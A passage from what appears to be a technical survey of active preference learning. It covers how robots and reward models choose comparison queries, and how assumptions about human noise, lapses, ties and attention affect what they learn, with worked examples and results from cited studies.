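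*ActiveUltraFeedback* reports evidence in favour of comparing replies that differ greatly in quality. For each prompt, 30 language models write replies, and a reward model estimates each reply's reward with a margin of uncertainty. One selection rule, DeltaUCB, picks the pair in which one reply could most plausibly be much better than the other. Another draws random rewards from the distribution that represents these uncertain estimates, then pairs the highest-scoring reply with the lowest-scoring one.

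These rules produced better training data than the established alternatives, and matched or beat earlier methods with as little as one sixth of the labelled data. This is hard to reconcile with Shen and colleagues' tests, where the maximum-difference rule did worse than D-optimal design. Part of the explanation may be that *ActiveUltraFeedback* also uses its comparisons to train the language model itself, and a pair with one good and one bad reply may be useful for that even when the answer is predictable. Its labels came from a large language model, so neither project tested how human errors vary with the difference between replies.

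### Informative queries and good behaviour

A robot that asks only the most informative questions may not appear to improve. In *Improving through Interaction*, Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025) explain why with a geometric argument about the two terms of expected information gain. The first term, the system's uncertainty about the answer, is greatest when ψ is at right angles to the estimated weights. The second, the person's uncertainty, is smallest when the margin is large, so Dennler and colleagues conclude that the options should be as far apart as possible. However, distance only helps if some plausible weights give a large margin in that direction.

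Suppose every trajectory's feature vector has length at most 1, and the estimated weights have length 1. Two trajectories with the same estimated reward r can then be at most 2√(1 − r²) apart. This limit is 2 if both have a reward of 0, but only 1.2 if both have a reward of 0.8. If the belief is equally uncertain in every direction and each pair is as far apart as possible, the variance of the margin for the pair with reward 0.8 is only 36% as large. Asking about mediocre trajectories is therefore more informative, so the robot keeps showing them to the user even after it has learned what the user likes.

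Dennler and colleagues propose a compromise called CMA-ES-IG. It builds on CMA-ES, a search algorithm that samples options from a Gaussian distribution and moves the distribution towards those the person ranks highly. CMA-ES often shows options that are nearly the same. CMA-ES-IG draws many samples, sorts them into clusters and shows the centre of each cluster, so the options are further apart. It doesn't calculate the information gain itself.

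They simulated 100 users who each ranked four trajectories 30 times. The table gives averages over the whole session. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the true and estimated weights, and quality is the average true reward of the trajectories shown:

| Number of features | Alignment, information gain | Alignment, CMA-ES-IG | Quality, information gain | Quality, CMA-ES-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
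| 4 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| 32 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.53 |

The zeros for quality match the geometric argument. Choosing queries by information gain also learned the weights more accurately when there were few features, as the theory predicts, but it fell behind with 16 or more, perhaps because the best query becomes much harder to find. With 32 features, the search took about six seconds per query, compared with five milliseconds for CMA-ES-IG.

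Fourteen people then used the methods to teach a robot arm to hand over objects and a small social robot to make expressive gestures. On average, they ranked CMA-ES-IG first and information gain last. They also thought the robot adapted more to their input with CMA-ES-IG, but found its questions only slightly easier than information gain's, and that difference was not statistically significant. People could answer information gain's questions without much trouble, so their complaint about it seems to be the lack of visible progress.

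### When the available options limit ψ

A system can only ask about trajectories that exist. If a delivery robot's map contains no grass, the system cannot learn from any answer how much the user minds the robot driving over grass. If all the routes between two points are nearly the same, every available ψ is short.

In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025) deal with this by changing the map. Their method, CRED, draws several different weight vectors from the belief and finds the best route for each. It then picks the pair of routes with the highest expected information gain. An outer search repeats this on many imagined maps, for example with gravel in place of grass, and keeps the map that gives the best query.

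In tests with ten simulated users, on a grid with four types of terrain and on a street network, CRED settled on the true reward within 15 queries. The next best method, which chose between randomly generated routes, took about 25. On new grid maps, routes planned with CRED's learned weights earned on average 0.7% less than the best possible reward, compared with 4.4% less for the random-route method. On real street maps, the shortfalls were 0.01% for CRED and 0.33% for the random-route method, a difference that was not statistically significant.

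Neither half of the method worked well alone. On the grid, choosing routes from sampled weights without changing the map left a shortfall of 4.5%, about the same as the random-route method. Changing the map while planning routes from the average of the belief gave 4.8%. A new map helps only if the system also looks for routes that separate the plausible weights. Tung and colleagues assume that the user's weights stay the same on every map, including imaginary ones, and tests with simulated users can't show whether that is true of people.

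### Learning from response times

A person's response time can be informative even when their answer is predictable. People usually decide quickly when they have a strong preference and slowly when the options are close. Li and colleagues therefore proposed in 2024 that response times be used alongside choices.

The *drift-diffusion model* from psychology shows how much decision times could add. In this model, a person gathers noisy evidence that drifts towards the better option at a speed proportional to the margin m, and answers when the evidence reaches a fixed threshold on either side. The choices then follow the logistic model exactly. With β = 1, the average decision time is proportional to tanh(m/2)/m, so it is about a third as long at a margin of 6 as at a margin near zero.

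If the system knows the threshold and records both the choice and the time, the factor p(1 − p) in the Fisher information becomes tanh(m/2)/(2m):

| Margin m | Choice only | Choice and response time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 0.083 |

Response times add no information when the person is indifferent, but at a margin of 6 they make the answer over 30 times as informative. With response times, a margin of 2.4 is no longer optimal, because m² times the new factor keeps growing with the margin.

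In practice the benefit would be smaller. Decision times vary a lot, with a standard deviation of more than half the average at a margin of 6. Recorded times also include the time spent reading the replies or watching the clips, and a user who stops to answer the phone looks the same in the data as one who can't decide.

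## Setting the noise level

The examples so far have used β = 1, both for the person answering and for the system's model of that person. In practice, the user's reliability is unknown, so a designer has to choose a value or find a way to estimate one. We write β̂ for this assumed value and β for the true one. The assumed value determines how far each answer moves the system's belief and affects which queries look worth asking.

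### Effects on updates and on query choice

Suppose the user is of type F, with w = (2, 1) and β = 1. At ψ = (1, −1), they pick the slower trajectory by mistake 27% of the time. Each answer multiplies or divides the odds of F by e^β̂, where β̂ is the value of β the system assumes. One wrong answer therefore lowers the probability of F from 50% to 27% if β̂ = 1, but to 5% if β̂ = 3.

An extreme value shows the effect on query choice. The table compares what three queries are worth with what a system would expect if it assumed β̂ = 30:

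| Feature difference ψ | Actual information gain, β = 1 (bits) | Gain expected with β̂ = 30 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, −0.1) | 0.002 | 0.72 |
| (1, 0) | 0.026 | 0.00 |
| (1, −1) | 0.16 | 1.00 |

If only the first two queries were available, the system would ask about the nearly identical trajectories. It would then assign 95% probability to F or to C, depending on the answer, although the user gets this question right only 52.5% of the time. It would not choose (1, 0) because it predicts no errors there, and F and C differ only in their error rates on that query.

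If β is set too low, the system chooses differences that are too long. The best margin for measuring the weights precisely in a fixed direction is 2.4/β. When the true β is 1, a system that uses β̂ = 2 chooses a margin of 1.2 and gets 58% of the maximum Fisher information, while one that uses β̂ = 0.5 chooses a margin of 4.8 and gets 42%. For this purpose, underestimating β by a factor of two loses slightly more information than overestimating it by the same factor.

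### When a wrong value does no harm

Answers depend on β and w only through their product, so a system that can choose any length for w can compensate for a wrong β̂. If it uses β̂ = 3 for the user above, it will eventually estimate w as (0.67, 0.33) instead of (2, 1), and the probabilities it predicts for answers will all be correct. A prior slows this adjustment. Under the prior N(0, I), using β̂ = 3 instead of 1 triples the standard deviation of the product, so the system at first predicts more decisive answers than the user will give.

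If the length of w is capped, the system can compensate for a β̂ that is too high but not for one that is too low. Suppose the cap is 1. The user's βw has length 2.24, so with β̂ = 1 the system can't represent someone so reliable. With β̂ = 3 it can, by setting the length of w to 0.75. Under a cap, overestimating β is therefore safer than underestimating it.

If the designer fixes the length of w, the system cannot compensate for a wrong β̂ by changing that length. Suppose w is fixed at the length of F and C. For a query with equal and opposite margins, such as ψ = (1, −1), β̂ multiplies the log-odds, so it affects the system's confidence but not which hypothesis is more probable. On other queries, a wrong β̂ can also change which hypothesis is more probable.

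Take ψ = (1, 0) again, where the margin is 2 under F and 1 under C. An F user picks the slower trajectory about one time in eight. After seven correct answers and one mistake, a system with β̂ = 1 gives F a probability of 62%. With β̂ = 3, an F user would almost never make a mistake, so the system treats the mistake as evidence of a weaker preference for speed and gives C a probability of 93%. More answers make this worse, and on average about ten are enough to raise the probability of the wrong hypothesis to 95%.

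An underestimate can also mislead the system. With β̂ = 1/3, the system predicts many mistakes, so when a C user makes fewer, it infers a stronger preference for speed. It then drifts slowly towards F, taking about 80 answers on average to reach 95%.

A high β̂ also increases the penalty for an answer that contradicts w, to about β̂ times the size of the margin. The system therefore chooses a direction for w mainly to reduce these penalties, which are largest for mistakes on long feature differences.

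### Experiments in a gridworld

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested how much a wrong β̂ matters. Their simulated robot moved around a 10-by-10 grid with tiles of four colours and a goal in one corner. A reward function gave each colour a value, and they scaled the vector of four values to length 1 so the system couldn't compensate for a wrong β̂ by changing the vector's length. They represented the system's belief with 1,000 possible reward functions, few enough to apply Bayes' rule exactly.

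The simulated person could give a demonstration, compare two trajectories, or choose when to stop the robot. In a calibration phase, the person gave five pieces of feedback on each of four known reward functions. Since β was the only unknown, the researchers could pick the value that made this feedback most likely. The system then received five pieces of feedback about an unknown reward. The researchers scored the result by *regret*, which is 0 if the robot does as well as it would with the true reward, and 1 if it does no better than moving at random.

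When the feedback was very noisy, the fitted β led to much lower regret than a default of β̂ = 1, and about the same regret as the true β. When the person was more reliable than β̂ = 1 implies, the default did nearly as well as the fitted and true values. Overestimating β therefore caused much more regret than underestimating it.

Underestimating did increase the squared error in the reward values. Ghosal and colleagues explain this by noting that adding a constant to a reward can change its values without changing the best behaviour. Another likely reason is that an uncertain belief spreads over many directions, so its average is a short vector. Shortening a reward vector increases the squared error but doesn't change the best route.

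*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry for demonstrations. Its experiments paired gridworld demonstrators at four levels of reliability with each of the four assumed values. Slightly underestimating reliability seemed better than overestimating it, although the effect also depended on the number of demonstrations.

A fitted β can also help when the errors are not logistic. In one test, Ghosal and colleagues simulated a demonstrator who was short-sighted and also gave too much weight to intense moments. Regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with an exact model of both biases. For an over-optimistic demonstrator, fitting β made no difference.

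### Three propositions about the asymmetry

Ghosal and colleagues offer three propositions to explain why overestimating is worse:

1. If the person never errs, the true reward maximises the likelihood for every β̂.
2. The robot becomes more confident as β̂ rises.
3. If the person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as β̂ rises.

The third is the strongest argument for caution. For a comparison, the probability of a mistake under the true weights is σ(−β̂|m|), which is less than e^(−β̂|m|). A system with a high β̂ can therefore almost rule out the true reward after one mistaken answer.

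The other two are not true in general, as the query ψ = (1, 0) shows. A C user who never errs always picks the faster trajectory. The likelihood of that answer is σ(β̂) under C and σ(2β̂) under F, so for any positive β̂ the true weights are not the most likely ones. Confidence also doesn't always rise with β̂. After one such answer, the odds of F to C are 1.20 with β̂ = 1 but 1.05 with β̂ = 3. The proof of the second proposition compares β̂ = 0 with the limit of very large β̂, and doesn't show that confidence rises steadily between them. Both propositions are better read as intuitions about queries on which the hypotheses disagree.

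### What underconfidence costs

Ghosal and colleagues advise designers who can't estimate β accurately to err on the low side. The price is extra questions. Suppose the system repeats ψ = (1, −1) until it believes it is 95% sure of F or C, and the user's true β is 1:

| Assumed β̂ | Lead needed (answers) | Average number of questions | How often the system is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
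| 2 | 2 | 3.3 | 88% |
| 1 | 3 | 5.9 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 12.9 | 99.8% |
| 0.33 | 9 | 19.5 | 99.99% |

Halving β̂ roughly doubles the number of questions, which makes the system more accurate than the 95% the designer asked for. With a fixed number of questions, underconfidence does no harm here, because the same hypothesis ranks first whatever β̂ is. This may partly explain the low regret in the gridworld, where every system received five pieces of feedback.

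A system that asks only when a query's expected information exceeds a threshold may instead stop too early. With β̂ = 0.5, it expects 0.04 bits from ψ = (1, −1). If the threshold is 0.05 bits and no better query is available, it never asks, although the true expected information is 0.16 bits. Erring low on β̂ is therefore good advice for interpreting answers when w has a fixed length, but less clearly so for choosing queries or deciding when to stop.

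### Which type of feedback to ask for

If a person can give several types of feedback, β̂ also affects which type the system requests. Ghosal and colleagues tested this by using either the correct value or a default to select feedback, to interpret it, or both.

In one simulation, the person was very reliable at comparisons (β = 10), less so at stopping the robot (β = 1), and poor at demonstrations (β = 0.1). With a default of 1 for all three, the larger problem was in choosing which type of feedback to request, because the system had no basis for favouring comparisons. In another simulation, the true values were 0.5 for comparisons, 0.1 for stops and 1 for demonstrations, and the default was 10. The system still mostly requested demonstrations, the most reliable type, and the greater harm came from overestimating their reliability.

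The most informative type of feedback depends on β, even when the person is equally reliable at every type. Demonstrations were the most informative at high β, but comparisons were better at low β. A demonstrator chooses among every possible behaviour, and many of these are equally good under most of the plausible rewards, so a noisy demonstrator will often pick one of them and reveal little. A comparison can restrict the choice to two trajectories that distinguish between those rewards.

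This qualifies the earlier advice from Bıyık and colleagues to start with demonstrations. That order may suit someone who demonstrates the task competently, but a poor demonstrator may teach the system more by answering comparisons from the start.

### The user study

Seven people aged 21 to 58 then used the same gridworld. For each of five reward functions, the screen displayed the value of every colour, and the participant gave five demonstrations and five comparisons. The researchers made demonstrations difficult by making participants steer with arrow keys at six steps per second, and the marker kept sliding if they didn't press a key in time. Comparisons had no time limit, and the screen listed how many steps each trajectory spent on each colour.

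To test each reward function, the researchers fitted β to the participant's feedback on the other four. This gave 35 trials, with the following results:

| Feedback | Fitted β compared with β̂ = 1 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | fitted better | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | no significant difference | 0.34 |
| System chooses between them | fitted better | 0.0001 |

Fitting β helped most clearly when the system could choose the type of feedback. The study provides no evidence that it helps a system that uses comparisons alone. The participants answered the comparisons almost perfectly, so there was little noise to model, and people may be much less reliable when trajectories are harder to judge. The sample is also small, and trials from the same person are not independent.

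### Estimating β

A designer can measure β with calibration questions whose margins are known. If a user picks the better option in 73 of 100 questions with a margin of 1, the estimate of β is ln(73/27), or about 1. The best calibration questions have βm near 2.4, as do the best questions for measuring the length of w.

Even the best questions give only a rough estimate of β. With n answers, the standard error is about 1.5β/√n, or 34% of β with 20 answers. Reducing it to 10% takes almost 230 questions, more than many robots would ask about the task itself.

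Calibration also requires people to judge by someone else's reward. In the gridworld, participants had to remember and add up values from the screen, which may produce different errors from those people make when deciding what they like. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that calibration with an assigned reward may be difficult in some settings, and suggest fitting β to answers about an unknown reward instead.

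To do this, a system can hold a joint belief over β and w. Suppose it considers F and C equally likely, and likewise β = 1 and β = 3. If the user answers the query ψ = (1, −1) twice and gives opposite answers, the odds of β = 1 against β = 3 rise by a factor of 4.4. If the two answers match, those odds fall by a third. The system learns about the user's reliability without knowing which answer was right. It can still mistake indifference for carelessness, because a user who values speed and clearance equally would contradict themselves just as often.

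Estimating β and w jointly requires a convention that separates β from the length of w. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) first estimates the product of β and w, then estimates β separately by maximum likelihood and divides by it. If the estimate of one person's β is 10% too high, every margin estimated for that person is about 9% too small. This doesn't change which option is ahead in each pair, but it understates that person's stakes relative to other people's.

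### Different people

Annotators differ in care and expertise, so a system can give each annotator a separate β. In *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2024) also let each annotator's β vary by topic, since someone may judge answers about music well and answers about economics badly. Their method uses D-optimal design to choose both the comparison and the person who answers it.

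With a rationality coefficient of β, the Fisher information in an answer is

β²p(1 − p)ψψᵀ, where p = σ(βm).

The most reliable annotator is not always the best person to ask. When the options are equally good, someone with β = 2 provides four times as much information as someone with β = 1. At a margin of 3, the person with β = 1 provides over four times as much, because the more reliable person's answer is almost certain in advance.

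Liu and colleagues simulated 20 annotators, five topics and 1,000 answers, with β drawn at random between 0 and 2. The average error in the weights was 3.30 when they chose both comparisons and annotators at random. Choosing only the annotators well reduced it to 2.16, choosing only the comparisons well reduced it to 1.48, and choosing both reduced it to 1.25.

They then inflated the values of β used for selection by random amounts of up to 1, 2 or 3, and performance remained stable. This seems to conflict with the gridworld results, but the margins in their simulation average only about a quarter of a unit, so most answers were unpredictable with either the true or the inflated β. The ranking of the comparisons therefore probably changed little. They also tested only overestimates of β, and only in selection.

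For real data, they used PRISM, a collection of human ratings of chatbot replies, and divided its annotators into 14 groups and its questions into 22 topics. They estimated β and w jointly, setting β to 1 for every group on the first topic. This assumes that all 14 groups are equally reliable on that topic, which may not be true, and fixing just one value would have been enough to set the scale.

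A shared w creates a more serious problem. If nearly all annotators are of type F, a perfectly consistent C annotator disagrees with them on every query like (1, −1). The system may treat this difference in preferences as noise, estimate that annotator's β as near 0 and ignore their answers. Estimating β can't settle whether a reward model should represent an average, a subgroup or each individual, a question Liu and colleagues raise in their 2026 survey.

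### Different answers

One person's reliability can also change from question to question. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives each query its own β, which depends on how attentive the person is, and *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) gives each feature its own β. To use such a model, a system needs some sign of how reliable each answer is, which it can get by asking the person.

Suppose a user is sure half the time, with β = 3, and guesses the other half. If the system can't tell sure answers from guesses, one answer to ψ = (1, −1) provides 0.15 bits. If the user accurately reports whether the answer is a guess, it provides 0.36 bits on average.

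Zhang, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Vibrotactile Preference Learning*, used stated confidence to personalise the vibrations of an Xbox controller. Thirteen people each compared 40 pairs of vibrations that varied in intensity, rhythm and two other properties, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The system modelled the reward with a *Gaussian process*, which can represent smooth functions that aren't weighted sums of features, and used a probit curve for the answers. The researchers set the noise for each rating through pilot studies and simulations:

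| Stated confidence | Noise scale | Chance of picking the better option at a margin of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 54% |
| 2 | 3.35 | 62% |
| 3 | 1.7 | 72% |
| 4 | 0.66 | 94% |
| 5 | 0.01 | almost 100% |

The percentages leave out a small constant allowance for other noise. A rating of 5 makes the system treat an answer as almost error-free, so someone who is often confident but wrong would cause the same problem as setting β̂ far too high. Zhang and colleagues note that people may use the scale differently and that one fixed mapping may not suit everyone.

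The system learns the rating only after it has asked the question, so it has to assume one nominal noise level for every pair when it chooses the next query. Its forecast can therefore be wrong even if the ratings are accurate. For the user who is sure half the time, a nominal β̂ of 1.5, the average of 3 and 0, would give a forecast of 0.31 bits instead of 0.36. Among pairs with the same predicted margin, the system also can't tell which are likely to leave the user unsure.

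After the 40 comparisons, which took about 13 minutes on average, the model correctly predicted 92.3% of choices in a validation round. But each person answered only four validation questions, and one of these compared the predicted best signal with the predicted worst. The researchers didn't test a version without confidence ratings, so it's unclear how much the ratings contributed.

A system can also estimate the reliability of an answer without asking the person. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge how likely each choice was to reflect a cognitive bias, and lowered β for choices that seemed likely to be biased. They built training sets in which three quarters of the labels favoured a biased reply over a correct one. On the larger test set, the original language model answered 42.4% of questions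 correctly. Training with a separate β for each answer raised accuracy to 67.6%, while training with a fixed β of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1.0 lowered it to about 1.7%.

The fixed values unsurprisingly failed alike, because the reward model was a neural network that could rescale its rewards to compensate for β, and no single positive β changes which reply most of the labels favour. The improvement came from the judge's ability to recognise biased replies. Where the judge was more than 85% accurate, the share of correct answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β, but where the judge was close to guessing, the difference was at most one point. The labels were artificial, and with real annotators the same method could reduce the weight of a sincere preference that the judge rates as irrational.

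## When people's errors are not logistic

Even with a separate β for each answer, the logistic model assumes that errors become rare as the margin grows and that they favour neither option. But people also tap the wrong button, miss small differences, look at only one feature, or favour longer replies regardless of content. Each kind of error needs a different likelihood, and a query that looks valuable under the logistic model can be much less valuable under another.

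### Random lapses

Suppose a person answers at random some of the time, whatever the options are. If ε is the share of these answers, the *lapse rate*, the chance of choosing the first option becomes

p = ε/2 + (1 − ε)σ(βm).

Half of the random answers go to the first option, hence the ε/2. Christiano and colleagues used this form in 2017 with ε = 0.1, because they expected people to have a constant chance of error that doesn't vanish when the difference in reward is extreme. Every answer then has a probability between 0.05 and 0.95, so one answer can shift the odds between two hypotheses by a factor of at most 19. With β = 1 and even odds between F (w = (2, 1)) and C (w = (1, 2)), lapses have the following effect:

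| Feature difference ψ | Odds factor, no lapses | Odds factor, ε = 0.1 | Expected gain, no lapses (bits) | Expected gain, ε = 0.1 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, −0.1) | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| (1, −1) | 2.7 | 2.4 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| (3, −3) | 20 | 9.8 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| (6, −6) | 403 | 18 | 0.98 | 0.70 |

However clear the choice, a query can't yield more than 1 − h(0.05) = 0.71 bits.

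The two models differ most after a slip on an easy question. If an F user accidentally picks the slower trajectory at ψ = (6, −6), the logistic model divides the odds of F by 403, and six correct answers at ψ = (1, −1) are needed to restore them. The model with lapses divides the odds by 18, and between three and four such answers restore them.

The gradient of the log-likelihood changes in a similar way. Under the logistic model, an answer that contradicts a margin of 6 gives a gradient almost as long as ψ. With ε = 0.1, the gradient is only about 4% of that length, because a lapse is now the more likely explanation. But because the log-likelihood flattens out for very surprising answers, it is no longer concave, and the posterior can have false peaks.

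Lapses also make long feature differences less useful for measuring the weights precisely. With ε = 0.1, the most informative margin in a fixed direction falls from 2.4 to about 2, and the maximum Fisher information is about 40% lower than without lapses. At a margin of 4, the information is over 75% lower.

Lowering β can't reproduce the effect of a lapse rate. Someone with β = 1 and a lapse rate of ε = 0.1 errs 5.2% of the time at a margin of 6 and 29% of the time at a margin of 1. A logistic model with β ≈ 0.48 matches the error rate at a margin of 6 but predicts 38% at a margin of 1. A designer can estimate ε separately by including a few questions with obvious answers, since nearly all the errors on those will be lapses.

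Assuming lapses that never happen adds only a few questions. If the system repeats ψ = (1, −1) until the probability it assigns to either F or C reaches 95%, assuming ε = 0.1 for a user who never lapses raises the average number of questions from 5.9 to 8.3.

Researchers often test learning methods on simulated people who err at a fixed rate, whatever the margin. B-Pref, a benchmark published in 2021, includes a simulated teacher that reverses a fixed share of its answers. Reversing 5% of answers has the same effect as choosing 10% of them at random. Other B-Pref teachers follow the logistic curve, give more weight to the end of a clip, skip some questions or declare ties.

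In *To Go Far, Go Together*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained simulated running robots for 12 scripted users, once with error-free answers and once with B-Pref noise. Noise lowered their method's average satisfaction score from 0.51 to 0.39 in one of four settings, but the score rose slightly in the other three. With only three runs per setting, the rises may be due to chance. Such tests measure how well a method handles errors that a programmer chose, but they can't show how often real people make those errors.

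### Differences too small to notice

Someone who has to choose between two options that look the same can only guess. Bıyık and colleagues therefore let the person answer "about equal", using a model that builds on work by Krishnan in 1977. It adds a threshold δ, the smallest difference in reward that the person can perceive. With β = 1,

P(first) = σ(m − δ)

P(second) = σ(−m − δ)

P(about equal) = (e^(2δ) − 1) × P(first) × P(second).

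The three probabilities add up to one, and δ = 0 gives back the ordinary logistic model. For δ = 1, the value in most of their simulations, the formulas give:

| Size of the margin | Picks the preferred option | Answers "about equal" | Picks the other option | Error rate if forced to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29% | 46% | 25% | 47.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 38% | 12% | 27% |
| 3 | 88% | 10% | 2% | 4.7% |
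| 6 | 99.3% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.25% |

At a margin of 1, the share of wrong answers falls by more than half, but the share of correct answers also falls, from 73% to 50%. A drop in mistakes is therefore partly automatic and doesn't prove that the system learns more.

With an "about equal" option, a definite choice is stronger evidence. Picking the faster trajectory at ψ = (1, −1) multiplies the odds of F to C by 4.2 instead of 2.7. An answer of "about equal" leaves those odds unchanged, because the margins under F and C have the same size, but it is evidence for a user who values the two features equally, with w = (1.5, 1.5). At ψ = (3, −3), it raises the odds of that hypothesis against either F or C by a factor of 4.6. Without the option, the system would need two contradictory answers to learn about as much.

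Most queries also become a little more informative. At even odds between F and C, the expected gain rises from 0.16 to 0.18 bits for ψ = (1, −1) and from 0.72 to 0.77 bits for ψ = (3, −3). The largest proportional rise is for ψ = (1, 0), from 0.026 to 0.043 bits. Both kinds of users prefer the first trajectory in that query, but C users care less about speed, so they answer "about equal" 38% of the time, compared with 22% for F users.

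In simulations with 100 users, Bıyık and colleagues found that the "about equal" option consistently reduced wrong answers and sped up learning. When they repeated the simulations but discarded every "about equal" answer, learning slowed on the driving, tossing and reaching tasks, though hardly at all on the abstract linear system, so the answers themselves were usually informative. The option still helped when each user had a different δ between 0 and 2 and the algorithm had to learn it, although knowing δ helped more. All the simulated users followed the formulas above. In the studies with real people, participants had to pick one of the trajectories and could not answer "about equal".

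With a threshold of δ = 1, the option stops volume removal from giving its highest possible score to a query that compares identical trajectories. At δ = ln 2, or about 0.69, however, each of the three answers to such a query has probability one third, and the query gets the highest score again.

People use ties differently, as the annotators in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* did, so a single δ for everyone may fit poorly. A tie is also ambiguous because the person may have seen no difference between the two trajectories, or seen one and not cared about it.

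In 2025, Feng and colleagues proposed a different way to avoid hard choices. In their *distinguishability query*, the person sees two pairs of trajectories, picks the pair whose trajectories are easier to tell apart, and then states a preference only for that pair. The pick gives information about the size of the margins. Suppose one pair has ψ = (1, 0) and the other ψ = (1, −1). The margins have sizes 2 and 1 for an F user, but both have size 1 for a C user, so someone who finds the pair with ψ = (1, 0) easier probably values speed more.

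### Attention to some features only

A person watching a robot arm may notice how close it comes to a laptop and overlook how far the cup tilts. To represent this, *Asking Smarter Questions* gives each feature its own rationality coefficient:

P(first) = σ(β₁w₁ψ₁ + β₂w₂ψ₂ + …).

A feature with a coefficient of zero has no influence on the answer, as if it did not exist.

Suppose a C user compares two trajectories with ψ = (1, −1) but looks only at their speed. If they considered both features, they would prefer the slower trajectory, with a margin of −1. Instead, their margin is 1, so they pick the faster trajectory 73% of the time. A system that assumes users consider both features can't distinguish them from an F user, and after about six answers it will typically assign 95% probability to the wrong hypothesis.

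If the user watches only speed and the system accounts for this, the margins are 2 for F and 1 for C. Picking the faster trajectory then multiplies the odds of F by only 1.2, and the query's expected gain falls from 0.16 to 0.026 bits. A query whose options differ only in clearance provides no information.

This model was applied to a robot that had already received demonstrations from a person who neglected some features. The robot first sorts the features into those the person taught well, those they neglected, and those that don't matter for the task. It then builds a prior that keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, treats all weights on the neglected features as equally plausible, and holds the weights on irrelevant features near zero. The remaining uncertainty is concentrated on the neglected features, so choosing queries by information gain leads to questions about them.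 The robot can also tell the person which features it is unsure about and ask them to focus on those, in which case it sets β to zero for all the other features.

In simulation, a robot arm carried a utensil near a stove or a cup of coffee near a laptop. The researchers scored the learned weights by the true reward of the trajectories that ranked highest under those weights. Across 20 configurations, the new prior beat standard active learning by 13.0% on average after five queries and by 11.3% after ten. The largest difference was 30.8%, after four queries.

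Explanations had a more mixed effect. When the person had neglected two features, performance was about the same with or without explanations. With only one neglected feature, performance peaked early and then declined. The weight vector had a maximum length of 1, so as the weight on the explained feature grew, the others had to shrink. For example, if one weight rises from 0.3 to 0.9, the rest can have a combined length of at most 0.44. None of the answers showed how the person would trade off the explained feature against the others, so the shrinkage went uncorrected.

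Twelve people then took part in a study with the coffee task. The researchers gave them four objectives, such as keeping the mug upright, and asked them ten questions on each of two tasks, with and without the new prior and with and without explanations. Both additions improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for each), and they helped more together. Participants also found questions with explanations easier to answer (p = 0.002) and less work, but they did not feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature, and another liked balancing the features personally.

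These comments suggest that people don't fully ignore the other features when a robot asks them to, although the zero coefficients assume they do. The study can't measure how much this matters, because the robot changed its likelihood whenever it gave an explanation. The researchers also told the robot which feature the demonstrations had neglected, so the study doesn't show what happens when the robot sorts the features wrongly.

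### Close options and hidden differences

Attention can also vary between whole questions. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* writes the log-odds of choosing the first option as

η + βm,

where β depends on how much attention the person gives to that question. The term η is a lean towards one option for reasons unrelated to reward, such as its position on the screen.

A comparison can be hard because it is *close* (the options are about equally good) or because the difference is *hidden* (one option is much better, but seeing why takes effort). Annotators may split evenly between two equally good chatbot replies, and also between a sound reply and a fluent one with a subtle error. The logistic model with a fixed β gives both pairs a margin near zero. Hidden differences matter most to developers who want to catch subtle errors.

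When answers are close to even, the information about the margin is proportional to the square of β, so a tenth of the attention gives about a hundredth of the information. At a margin of 3 and β = 1, one answer identifies the better option with 95% reliability. At β = 0.1, reaching the same reliability by majority vote takes about 120 answers. At even odds between F and C, a system that assumes full attention would expect 0.72 bits from ψ = (3, −3) but get 0.016 when β is 0.1.

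Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. Suppose options A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. People compare B with C attentively and the other pairs less so, and pick the better option with these frequencies:

| Pair | Better option | How often people pick it |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | 60% |
| A and C | A | 60% |
| B and C | B | 88% |

The majority is right every time, but if people compare each pair equally often, a fitted logistic model ranks B above A, with rewards of about 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C. This happens because B beats C by a wide margin and A beats C by a small one, and the model has only one number per option to fit both results.

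More answers can't solve the problem, because suitable values of β and η can make any set of rewards fit the same choices. The system needs information beyond the choices themselves, such as response times. In an existing dataset, 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The average response took 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was greatest. A single choice carried 0.0001 bits of information about the size of the difference, compared with 0.035 bits for the response time. Response times may be less informative about preferences between chatbot replies, because judging angles is a different task.

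### What a fitted model recovers

The ranking of A, B and C also depends on how often people compare each pair, even if their preferences within each pair stay the same. If only a tenth of the comparisons are between B and C and the other two pairs share the rest equally, the fitted rewards are 0.65 for A and 0.49 for B, so A ranks first.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that fitting a logistic model finds the reward whose predicted choice probabilities are closest, on average, to the true ones. They measure the gap for each pair by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the extra penalty for predicting with the wrong probabilities, and weight each pair by how often it appears in the data. If some reward matches the true probabilities exactly, the fit recovers those probabilities for every pair that people compared.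 If no reward does, changing the mix of pairs can change the fitted reward, even with unlimited data.

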